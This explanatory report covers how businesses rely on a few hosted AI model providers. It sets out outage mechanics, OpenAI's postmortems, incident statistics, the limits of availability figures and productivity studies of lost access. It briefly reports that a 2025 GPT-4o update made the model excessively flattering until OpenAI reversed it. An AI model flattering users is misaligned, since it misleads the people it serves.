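# How businesses that depend on a few AI model providers fail and recover

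## How businesses use hosted models and the ways access can fail

A hosted model is an AI model that a company, called the provider, runs on computers it controls. Customers use the model over the internet without having their own copy, and usually pay for the amount of text that goes in and comes out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known providers. Businesses connect their own software to these models to answer customers' questions, write and check program code, and read or draft documents. They avoid the expense of running the hardware, but when the provider's service stops or changes, part of their daily work does too.

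### From the application to the chip

When a customer types a question into a shop's customer-service chatbot, the shop's software (the application) combines it with standing instructions and perhaps the customer's order history. The application also adds the name of the model to use and a secret key that identifies the shop's account.

Many companies use a gateway, which is software that sits between an application and several providers and routes each request to one of them. Some run their own gateway, and others rent one from a service such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through a single connection.

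The request then reaches the provider's API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to a hosted model. The provider checks the key and counts the request against the account's limits. According to OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra, accounts on the lowest listed tier may send 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute.

Anthropic's developer page *Model IDs and versioning* lists a request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the software that runs alongside the model behind the API. The router sends each request to machines that have the model loaded, the classifiers screen for misuse, and the sampling logic picks each next token from the probabilities the model computes.

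All of this runs on a cloud platform, a large pool of computers with its own network, storage and login systems, spread over data centres that the operator groups into regions. The chips are the lowest layer. When Anthropic's model Claude runs on Microsoft's cloud, it uses NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra systems joined by a fast internal network, according to Microsoft. The answer returns through the same layers, and a fault in any of them can leave the shop's customer without a reply.

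### Buying direct and buying through a cloud

A company can buy access to many models either from the developer or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell them alongside their other cloud services. The seller may not be the company that operates the machines the model runs on.

Amazon sells Claude in two ways. Its cloud business, AWS, runs Amazon Bedrock entirely on infrastructure it controls. Anthropic runs the other product, Claude Platform on AWS, which customers reach with an Amazon login. An outage confined to Anthropic's systems could therefore cut off Claude Platform customers but should not affect Bedrock customers.

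According to Microsoft, the OpenAI models in its Foundry catalogue run in Microsoft's own environment and do not interact with services that OpenAI operates. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions of Claude, one on Microsoft's Azure machines and one on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic operates both. Claude Fable 5.2 comes only in the second version, so a firm that buys it through Microsoft depends on Microsoft's login and billing in addition to Anthropic's machines.

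An application that uses features missing from another route also won't run there until it is rewritten. OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock on 1 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI says that AWS handles access, routing and quotas there, and that some features are missing, including hosted file search and image generation. The Azure-hosted version of Claude lacks code execution and file storage, and requests that use either return an error.

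### How many firms depend on how few providers

Official statistics measure how many firms use AI, but not which providers they use. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Earlier figures from the same survey are not comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

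Large firms are much more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a special supplement to the survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share using AI reached 50% to 60%. The paper also found that use was often narrow, with 57% of adopters using AI in three functions or fewer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The Census question covers any AI, including software on a firm's own computers, so it gives only a rough idea of how many firms depend on hosted models.

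The evidence on how business customers are divided between providers is private, and some of it comes from parties with a stake in the result. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, can see which AI providers its customers pay. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of these customers paid for AI in October 2026. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that the data cover more than 70,000 firms, lean towards technology companies and leave out many of the largest enterprises. Paying for AI also does not prove that a firm uses it in live operations.

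Surveys come closer to that. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a poll by the news outlet VentureBeat in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a poll of about 500 respondents by the research firm Enterprise Technology Research. For a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, asking specifically about models in production, meaning live operations. The firm invests in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. The yearly report *2026* (2026) from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that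 invests in Anthropic, estimates shares of enterprise spending on APIs.

| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Ramp customers paying the provider | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Enterprises naming it their main agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| SaaStr, March 2026 | Enterprises using it and planning to continue | 48% | 56% | 40% |
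| The Decoder, on a16z's survey | Large companies using it in production | 44% | 78% | – |
| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | Enterprise API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |

The order of the leading providers depends on the measure. Menlo and a16z also each rank a company they invested in first on spending, with a16z putting OpenAI's share at about 56%. The two surveys were months apart and covered different groups, so both could be right. The finding that a few providers lead is more consistent. Menlo estimated that the top three received 95% of API spending, up from 88% a year earlier, while open-source models received only 4% despite accounting for 19% of usage. VentureBeat found less concentration, with about two-thirds of respondents naming one of the three.

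*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, cites other publications for its figures that the three providers have about 80% of the market and that AWS, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing underneath. According to the report, nobody systematically tracks the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers.

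Many firms pay more than one provider. In Ramp's data, the shares of customers paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of customers pay for any AI, so at least 28.6% must pay both. That is at least half of the firms that pay for AI. The figures do not show whether those firms could move work from one provider to the other, or whether their engineers use one and their support desk the other.

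Some businesses depend on AI models much more than others. Kharazian puts the median firm's spending at $16.32 per employee a month, while the typical firm in the top 1% spends $10,200. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and customer support accounts for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

### What a model's name promises

Every request includes a model name, which can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is meant to stay fixed to one version so that, in OpenAI's words, "performance and behavior remain consistent". If the name is an alias, the provider can point it to a newer version. OpenAI's `chat-latest`, for example, follows whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed the model behind it on 24 June 2026 and again on 6 August, and it recommends a different model for live products.

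A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a snapshot. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot in its release notes, even as it announces that the underlying model has changed.

A true snapshot keeps a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, constant, but the software around them can change. Anthropic warns that updates to its router, classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour even when the model's name stays the same. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and told developers that some results might improve. A customer who had tuned a product to the old results would have had to read the release notes to learn why they had changed.

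### Five ways to lose access

- In an outage, requests fail or customers cannot reach the service, as on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together.
- In a silent change, the model keeps answering under the same name but behaves differently, without warning to customers, as when an OpenAI update in 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that the company reversed it a week later, an episode that Trout and colleagues recount.
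- In a retirement, the provider switches a model off for good under its normal schedule, as OpenAI did with the image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026.
- In a withdrawal, an order or a decision removes a working model outside that schedule, as in June 2026, when a government order took two Claude models out of service.
- In an individual cut-off, one customer's requests fail while everyone else's go through, for instance because the customer has reached the monthly spending cap that OpenAI has let organisations set since 22 July 2026.

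These failures call for different responses, but errors don't always identify which one has happened. A request to a retired Google model typically returns error 404, according to Google Cloud, and a customer over its OpenAI spending cap gets error 429. A silent change produces no error. Trying again later may be enough in an outage, but a customer using a retired model has to move to another.

Retirement is also the one failure whose date is known in advance. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove three older image models on 1 December. Such a notice, called a deprecation, can still confuse developers. In a thread on OpenAI's forum entitled *Clarification needed*, developers had to work out whether a shutdown set for 11 December 2026 covered only the dated names of the GPT-5 models or the short names too. One reply explained that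 the short name is an alias for the dated model, so an application calling `gpt-5` was using a version due to be shut down.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Availability is the share of time for which a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so

yearly downtime = (1 − availability) × 8,760 hours.

A service with 99% uptime is down for about 88 hours a year. At 99.5% it is down for about 44 hours, at 99.9% for just under 9 hours, and at 99.99% for about 53 minutes.

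An application that needs several services at once works only while all of them do. Suppose that it calls a model available 99.5% of the time, through a cloud and a gateway that each manage 99.9%. If the failures are independent, meaning that trouble in one makes trouble in another neither likelier nor less likely, the chance that all three work at a given moment is the product of the three figures:

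0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.993.

The application is up 99.3% of the time and down for about 61 hours a year. The model alone would have cost it 44.

A chain of services is down for longer than its least reliable link because each link adds its own downtime. Here the model contributes 43.8 hours and the other two links 8.8 each, for a total of 61.3. If the links fail independently, the exact total is about six minutes lower, because two links are occasionally down at once and that time counts only once. If every cloud and gateway failure fell within a model outage, the total would be the model's 43.8 hours. Independence therefore matters only moderately in a chain, but far more for a backup, which is useless if the same fault takes it down too.

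A provider's service-level agreement, its contractual promise of availability, normally covers only its own layer. Three suppliers could each meet their agreements while the shop's chatbot fell short of all three figures. Raising the model's availability from 99.5% to 99.9% would cut the application's downtime by 35 hours a year, while raising the gateway's from 99.9% to 99.99% would cut it by just under 8.

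## Outages at a single provider

Providers rarely explain their outages in detail, but OpenAI published detailed postmortems for two long ones, on 11 December 2024 and 10 June 2025. Both outages began with a change to the software that the models run on, a new monitoring tool in the first case and a routine operating-system update in the second. Both times, engineers knew about the problem almost immediately but needed hours to fix it.

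### December 2024: a monitoring tool that overloaded the clusters

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work that customers see, such as running models, and a control plane, which administers the cluster. The data plane can run largely without the control plane. The exception that mattered here was DNS, a directory that turns a service's name into a network address. OpenAI's services used DNS to find each other, and DNS needed the control plane.

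According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the outage grew out of a project to improve reliability. Engineers wanted closer measurements of the control planes, so they deployed a new telemetry service, a program that collects them. Its configuration made every node send costly requests to its cluster's Kubernetes API servers, the part of the control plane that receives instructions. (These are separate from the API that customers use.)

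Each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work rose in proportion to the number of nodes, a cluster ten times as large would send ten times as many requests, each needing ten times as much work, and the total load would be a hundred times as high. A test on a small cluster could therefore miss the problem. The engineers ran one on 10 December, in a staging cluster that customers do not use, and saw nothing wrong. They had also checked that the new service would not use too much processor time or memory in any cluster, but had not checked its effect on the API servers.

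The change went out to every cluster between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time the next day. The API servers in most of the large clusters failed under the load. Customers did not notice immediately, because each node keeps a temporary copy of the addresses it has looked up. As these copies expired over about twenty minutes, services could no longer find one another's addresses. They also requested new addresses all at once, which put more load on the control planes.

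Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13, three minutes before customers were affected, and the engineers had found the cause by 3:16. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rollout still continued until 3:20. OpenAI monitored the health of the services, which the temporary copies kept running, but did not monitor the health of the clusters closely enough.

To fix the outage, engineers had to remove the telemetry service, but they could not reach the control planes it had overwhelmed. They tried to regain access by shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interface, and adding API servers, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, eighty minutes after the diagnosis. Some others stayed slow because many services tried to download what they needed at once. ChatGPT was fully back at 7:01 and the API at 7:38, four hours and 22 minutes after the first errors.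 That is half the downtime a service with 99.9% availability can have in a year.

OpenAI promised to release infrastructure changes in phases and to monitor both its services and its clusters during each release. It said it would test whether the data plane can keep running without the control plane, and work to remove the dependence on Kubernetes for DNS. It also promised to set up an emergency route to the API servers and to regularly practice replacing an entire cluster quickly.

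### June 2025: an automatic update that disconnected the GPU servers

Six months later, OpenAI's engineers again lacked an emergency tool they needed. The company runs models on cloud servers with GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation, and these servers updated their operating systems automatically every day. According to OpenAI's postmortem, the update on the night of 9 June restarted the program that manages a server's network connections. That program conflicted with another networking program on the same machines. The conflict removed all the routes, the entries that determine where a machine sends its traffic, and the servers lost their network connections.

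The update ran automatically across many machines, so a single conflict took a significant number of servers out of service. Alerts fired immediately, at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time. At 1:45 a.m. the error rate was still only about 5%, while OpenAI rebalanced its remaining capacity. At 2 a.m. engineers began to re-image the affected machines, wiping them and reinstalling their software. Errors were worst between 2 and 8 a.m., during the European working day (11 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Paris and Berlin). They peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API.

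OpenAI did not deploy automation to restart the remaining machines until 6:49 a.m. Most capacity had returned by 8 a.m., the API was fully back at 12:30 p.m., and OpenAI lists the end of the incident as 3 p.m., more than fifteen hours after it began. It blames part of the delay on the lack of "break-glass tooling" to restore a disconnected server's network quickly.

In December, OpenAI had promised emergency "break-glass" access to the Kubernetes API servers, but the June failure was in the network settings of individual machines. It had also promised phased rollouts for all infrastructure-related configuration changes. The daily update evidently wasn't phased, since OpenAI responded by turning off automatic updates on the GPU machines so that it could control when they ran. It also changed the settings that had caused the conflict, and said it was auditing other machines for similar risks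 and planning regular disaster-recovery drills.

ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business, suspected from the outage's length that a change in OpenAI's own systems had caused it. Outages caused by overload alone usually end within hours, as traffic falls or the provider adds capacity. The postmortem later confirmed that this was the cause.

Customers can work around some of a partial failure like June's by retrying, since three in four API requests still succeeded at the worst point. If failures strike at random, software that tries each request up to three times loses only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, of them. But at a 25% failure rate, a request needs 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33 attempts on average to succeed, so if every customer retried until it got an answer, a service already short of machines would receive a third more traffic. Failures also may not be random, and a customer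 whose requests happened to depend on the disconnected servers could have had a much higher failure rate than average.

For at least one business, the disruption continued for more than ten hours after OpenAI considered it over. Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025) concerns Prepr, a software company whose product has AI features that rely on OpenAI. Prepr's incident opened about six hours after the servers began to drop out and closed 19 hours and 51 minutes later.

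### Counting bad days from users' complaints

How often such failures happen is harder to establish than how one of them unfolded. Ookla, an internet measurement company, owns Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of 3.7 million American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. The reports concerned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Microsoft.

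Ookla counted a day as a "high-signal disruption day" when a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI products had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

The threshold of ten times a service's median daily reports is low for a service that grew quickly from a small base. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025. If Ookla took each median over the whole period, about 195 of the 471 days behind Claude's median were close to zero. The median, the 236th-lowest day, would then be only the 41st lowest of the remaining 276 days, which is a quiet day by Claude's later standards. A service with a median of 100 reports reaches the threshold at 1,000, while one with a median of 1,500 can receive 14,000 in a day without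 reaching it.

Claude did have reliability problems in early 2026. Users filed 314,996 problem reports in the first quarter, with nearly three times as many in March as in February. Ookla could not trace the pattern to any single outage. The problems clustered around surges in demand and new model releases, as use of Claude's coding and office tools grew. Anthropic's own availability figures for roughly the same months were also poor.

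ChatGPT's record improved by one measure. The monthly median of its daily user reports fell 46%, from a peak of 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, even as its audience grew to more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. This suggests that minor faults became rarer for each user, although people may also have become less inclined to report them. The median is barely affected by rare, severe outages such as the one on 2 December 2025, when ChatGPT drew about 68,000 reports, one of the largest spikes for any of the four AI products.

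Downdetector is also a poor guide to what businesses experience through an API, because most of its reports come from people using an app or a website. The reports don't show where a fault lies, either. According to *Ookla*, a summary from the Communications Society of the engineering association IEEE, a failed prompt or a login loop can originate in the product, the provider's routing and capacity controls, a cloud platform or the network in front of it.

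### Counting incidents from the providers' notices

Providers' status pages, which list current and past problems, allow a more direct count. For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues wrote software to collect every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had reported on these pages up to the end of August 2024. They collected more than 500 incident reports covering eight services. For each incident, they measured the time from the provider's first notice to its announcement that the problem was over, and the time until the next incident began.

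The median incident lasted between 46 and 79 minutes, depending on the service. For ChatGPT, Claude, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, the median gap between incidents was about two days. More than 90% of incidents at each provider ended within ten hours, so OpenAI's June 2025 outage would have been among the longest 10%.

Anthropic's API recovered faster than OpenAI's by median incident length (46 minutes against 74) but more slowly by mean (2.81 hours against 2.56), because a few very long incidents raise the mean sharply. Across all services, 7.7% of Anthropic's incidents lasted more than a day, against 6.0% of OpenAI's.

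Even these durations are approximate, as an outage on 10 April 2024 illustrates. Chu and colleagues compared OpenAI's notices with complaints on Downdetector, which began to climb around 17:30 UTC. OpenAI posted its first notice at 17:56. Its engineers identified the cause at 20:39 and had a fix in place ten minutes later, after which complaints fell sharply. OpenAI declared the incident over at 20:56. The official record therefore starts about 26 minutes after complaints began to climb and ends several minutes after service had begun to recover. At most of the eight services, checking that a fix had worked took up more than half of the recorded time.

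In the study, about 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services the researchers tracked (the API, the Claude chatbot and the developer console), while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. A customer who switched from the Claude API to the Claude chatbot during an incident would often have found both affected. The researchers saw no correlation in outages between providers, but their data end two years before ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together in September 2026.

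In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) counts 5,868 incidents at 30 companies from January 2025 to 28 October 2026. Wu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, combined status pages with postmortems, archived copies and outside trackers. Companies file incident notices differently, so the raw notices are hard to compare. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot opened 35 consecutive hourly tickets for a single outage on 10 July 2026. After merging such duplicates, Wu separated out the disruptions that lasted one to 24 hours and affected developers, for instance through an API or a coding tool.

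| January 2025 to 28 October 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw notices | 1,529 | 1,299 |
| Distinct incidents | 727 | 650 |
| Developer disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | 303 | 175 |
| Their total length | 838 hours | 887 hours |
| Their average length | 2.8 hours | 5.1 hours |

Anthropic and OpenAI each had roughly one incident a day. Disruptions of at least an hour reached developers about every two days at Anthropic and every four at OpenAI, but OpenAI's lasted nearly twice as long, so total disruption time was almost equal. The broad pattern that Chu and colleagues found up to 2024 had continued, with more frequent failures at Anthropic and slower recovery at OpenAI.

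Providers publish few causes, so both studies have limited evidence about why outages happen. Only 6% of the reports that Chu and colleagues collected came with a postmortem, and Anthropic had published none for its API. According to Wu, 95% of status reports at the companies that develop models give no root cause. Among the disruptions at these companies with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud company that the provider depended on, 20% from changes to software or settings, 19% from too little capacity, 15% from bugs and 14% from network routing. In one example from the largest group, OpenAI traced errors in ChatGPT and its API to botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. These shares may overstate the role of outside companies, since a provider has less reason to keep quiet about a fault that isn't its own.

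### What Microsoft's internal records add

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Microsoft researchers Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the company's internal database, which holds engineers' discussions of incidents and records of their causes and repairs. They gathered hundreds of thousands of incidents connected with generative AI between June 2020 and February 2024, and an equal number from other cloud services for comparison. To identify causes, they read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand, and two researchers labelled these independently with near-perfect agreement. Because of company policy, the paper gives only percentages and relative times, not actual counts or repair times.

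Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out GPUs, failed networks and storage faults, caused 27.2% of the severe incidents. Wrong or missing settings caused 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, misuse by customers 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. Half of the incidents showed up as slow or failing service, and another 36% as failures to deploy a model or the resources it needed. In the remaining 14.5%, the service responded normally but gave bad answers, or a content filter misfired.

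The AI services were harder to monitor and slower to repair than the others. Automatic monitors missed 38.3% of their incidents, which customers or engineers had to report, compared with 13.7% for the other services. Repairs took 1.7 times as long on average. Much of this may be because the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and their monitors were often adapted from tools built for other software. But every kind of fix took longer, and Chen and colleagues also blame the difficulty of diagnosis. A strange answer can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a badly written request.

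Engineers repaired the underlying code during the incident in only 7.6% of cases and reversed a recent change in 15.2%. Another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. The speed of a rollback depends on whether engineers can still reach the machines. OpenAI needed to reverse a change in December 2024 but could not because its engineers had lost access.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), who work at Microsoft, studied incidents in inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* covers 156 incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves models to customers. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause, and a second labelling of 31 of them agreed with the first in about 90% of cases.

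The later study attributed 60% of the incidents to the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its output. It attributed 20% to infrastructure, 16% to the model's configuration and 4% to operations. The 60% differs less from the earlier study than it appears to. Its largest item, at 40%, is timeouts, in which a request takes too long and the connection closes. A timeout is as much a symptom as a cause, so Chen and colleagues might have filed the same event under degraded performance and looked for an underlying cause.

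Of the incidents, 96% affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. Engineers only monitored the problem in 48% of incidents, while 28% needed an urgent change to code or settings. One such change kept connections alive during long requests, partly by sending answers in pieces as the model generated them. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025. The study linked this drop to the change but did not establish that the change caused it.

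Some repairs took far longer than the providers' public notices would lead a customer to expect. A quarter of these Microsoft incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May, while the incidents in the public notices usually ended within ten hours. The two sets cover different companies and periods, and some of Microsoft's incidents could wait for office hours. Still, a fault in one model that few customers use can last a day or more without looking like an outage from outside. The sample also leaves out the worst events, because Ranganathan and colleagues included only incidents rated 2 or 2.5 on Microsoft's severity scale, which runs from 0 (most critical) to 4.

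### What availability percentages leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their availability over a rolling 90 days. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the figures a reporter recorded on 4 September 2026, and the hours in the table are calculated from them.

| Service | Availability over 90 days | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
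| OpenAI Codex (coding tool) | 100% | none |
| Claude website | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |

The Claude API had been worse in the spring, when Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls that level substandard for enterprise use. Chu and colleagues calculated that the API averaged 99.92% between July 2023 and August 2024. ChatGPT's availability hardly changed, from an average of 99.66% up to August 2024 to 99.64% in September 2026, while OpenAI's API rose from 99.82% to 99.94%. One bad week can noticeably change a 90-day figure, so these comparisons are rough.

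The percentages also rest on a formula that favours the provider. Up to August 2024, at least, status pages separated major outages, which hit most users, from partial ones, and counted each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 of a minute:

counted downtime = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes.

Anthropic classed all 25 of its API's outages in that period as partial. They lasted 1,675 minutes but counted as 502 minutes of downtime, which gave the API an uptime of 99.92%. Counting every minute in full would have given 99.72%. The discount makes sense for an average across all customers, since a partial outage doesn't affect most of them, but it leaves out 70% of the downtime for a customer whose requests all failed.

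Averaging across models has a similar effect. OpenAI notes on its status pages that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error. Suppose a provider offers ten equally popular models and one of them fails completely for ten hours. An average weighted by traffic would show one hour of downtime, even though a business that built its product on that model lost ten hours of service.

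Some incidents may not reduce the availability figure at all. On 3 September OpenAI logged almost two hours of "Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex", but the next day Codex's availability still stood at 100%. Chu and colleagues found that some incidents with slight effects never appeared in the outage record, which may explain the unchanged figure. Severity labels can also understate an incident. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), an outside tracker's copy of OpenAI's notices, lists the fifteen-hour failure of June 2025 as "Minor". The copied notices also report continuing errors in ChatGPT's voice mode at 22:32 UTC, half an hour after the postmortem's time for the full recovery of all services.

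Providers write their own status pages and tend to post notices after users have noticed a problem. On 3 September, complaints rose on Downdetector before the official entries appeared. A page that measures availability also gives little information about quality, because a model that returns gibberish without an error message still counts as available. Such faults were among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft.

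The timing of an outage also matters. The incidents that Chu and colleagues counted at OpenAI and Anthropic clustered on weekdays, with peaks between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. The Claude website's 13 hours of downtime are 0.6% of the 90-day period, which includes nights and weekends. If they all fell during the working hours of an American office with a 40-hour week, they would be about 2.5% of those hours.

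The developer disruptions in Wu's registry add up to 838 hours at Anthropic and 887 at OpenAI. If none overlapped, each total is more than 5% of the 22 months. The published figures imply much less disruption over their latest 90 days, 0.5% for the Claude API and 0.06% for OpenAI's. Wu counts the full length of a disruption even if it affected only one model or a small share of requests, so 5% overstates what a typical customer lost. A business can find its own figure by logging its failed requests for the models it uses.

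## What work is lost when a model goes down

A firm can't tell how much work it lost from the length of an outage alone. NDTV reported a startup founder's claim, during a Claude outage, that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90%. The founder also admitted to having typed no code in two months. Researchers who measured output have mostly found average losses of between nothing and about 10%, but much of their evidence dates from 2023, when AI did far less of the work.

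### Sudden loss as an experiment

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a poor way to measure what AI contributes, because the two groups may also differ in skill or in the work they do. A better test would take AI away from randomly chosen workers, but such tests are becoming harder to run. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had this difficulty in its experiments on programmers and proposed shorter, more intense trials, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants would follow the rules. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had become unwilling to work without AI, even in a control group.

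An outage or a ban can serve as a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that changes conditions for some of them and not for others. Researchers usually compare the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group.

Suppose developers who lose access go from 10 finished tasks a week to 8, while similar developers who keep access go from 10 to 9 because of a public holiday. The estimated effect of losing access is −2 − (−1) = −1, or one fewer task a week. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost access. Researchers can partly check that by seeing whether the groups' output moved together beforehand.

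The measured loss is an average over the whole affected group, including people who never used the tool. If one developer in five relied on the tool and lost 30% of their output, the measured loss would be only 6%. It also leaves out losses people avoided by switching to a substitute.

### Losing one model in 2026

In June 2026 a US government order made Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all customers for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub from 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the coding tool Claude Code, and from a comparison group of 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change.

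The developers switched models within a day. Before the order, 82.3% of the affected group's pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true difference could be zero. The developers didn't slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model came back.

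These measures could easily miss a loss of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. Developers already merged more than nine in ten pull requests before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. Hua excluded the weekend after the order because pull requests from those days might contain code written earlier, so the results don't cover the first hours of disruption. Hua suspects that Fable 5 made little difference because developers mostly gave AI tasks that the older model could already do. The finding therefore applies to losing the best model while a good one remains easily available, and it offers little evidence about an outage of every model a firm uses.

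The damage also depends on whether a product needs the model while it runs. Wu, whose incident registry appears in the previous section, looked for changes in the activity of automated trading programs on two blockchains during AI outages. These programs profit from price differences between markets, or by trading just before and after someone else's order. Wu detected no decline in either kind of trade. The developers rely on AI assistants to write, test and release new programs, but the finished programs run without them. So an outage can delay the next version of a product without affecting the current one. A customer-service chatbot, by contrast, stops at once because it needs the model for every answer.

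### Delayed work, lost work and work that people can no longer do

Work is lost in an outage if it never gets finished, or gets finished too late to be useful. Other work is only delayed, and gets finished afterward, perhaps with some overtime. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both among ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to work for four days without large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. The researchers used diaries and interviews to learn what happened to particular tasks. The study had no comparison group, and the participants knew when it would end, so it can't show how much output would be lost in an unexpected outage.

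One graduate student put tasks off until the four days were over. An English teacher took much longer to find materials and had to rearrange the schedule or work overtime. An undergraduate gave up on organising information, which the AI would normally have done. The graduate student also stopped perfecting the English in messages to a professor, a loss that a count of messages sent would not show.

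The teacher worked more slowly without AI but could still do the job. The undergraduate, who had never tried coding without ChatGPT, said it might be impossible, and would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. People who can't work without AI are the least likely to volunteer for a study that takes it away, so such studies probably understate the problem.

Evidence from customer service is more reassuring. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the less skilled ones gained the most. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that during the assistant's occasional outages, agents who had used it still outperformed those who never had, which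 suggests that they had learned from its answers. But these agents dealt with customers themselves, and a firm whose chatbot answers customers alone may have too few trained people to take over.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Several older studies rely on a single event, the four-week suspension of ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI cut off access at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an early version of a paper by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

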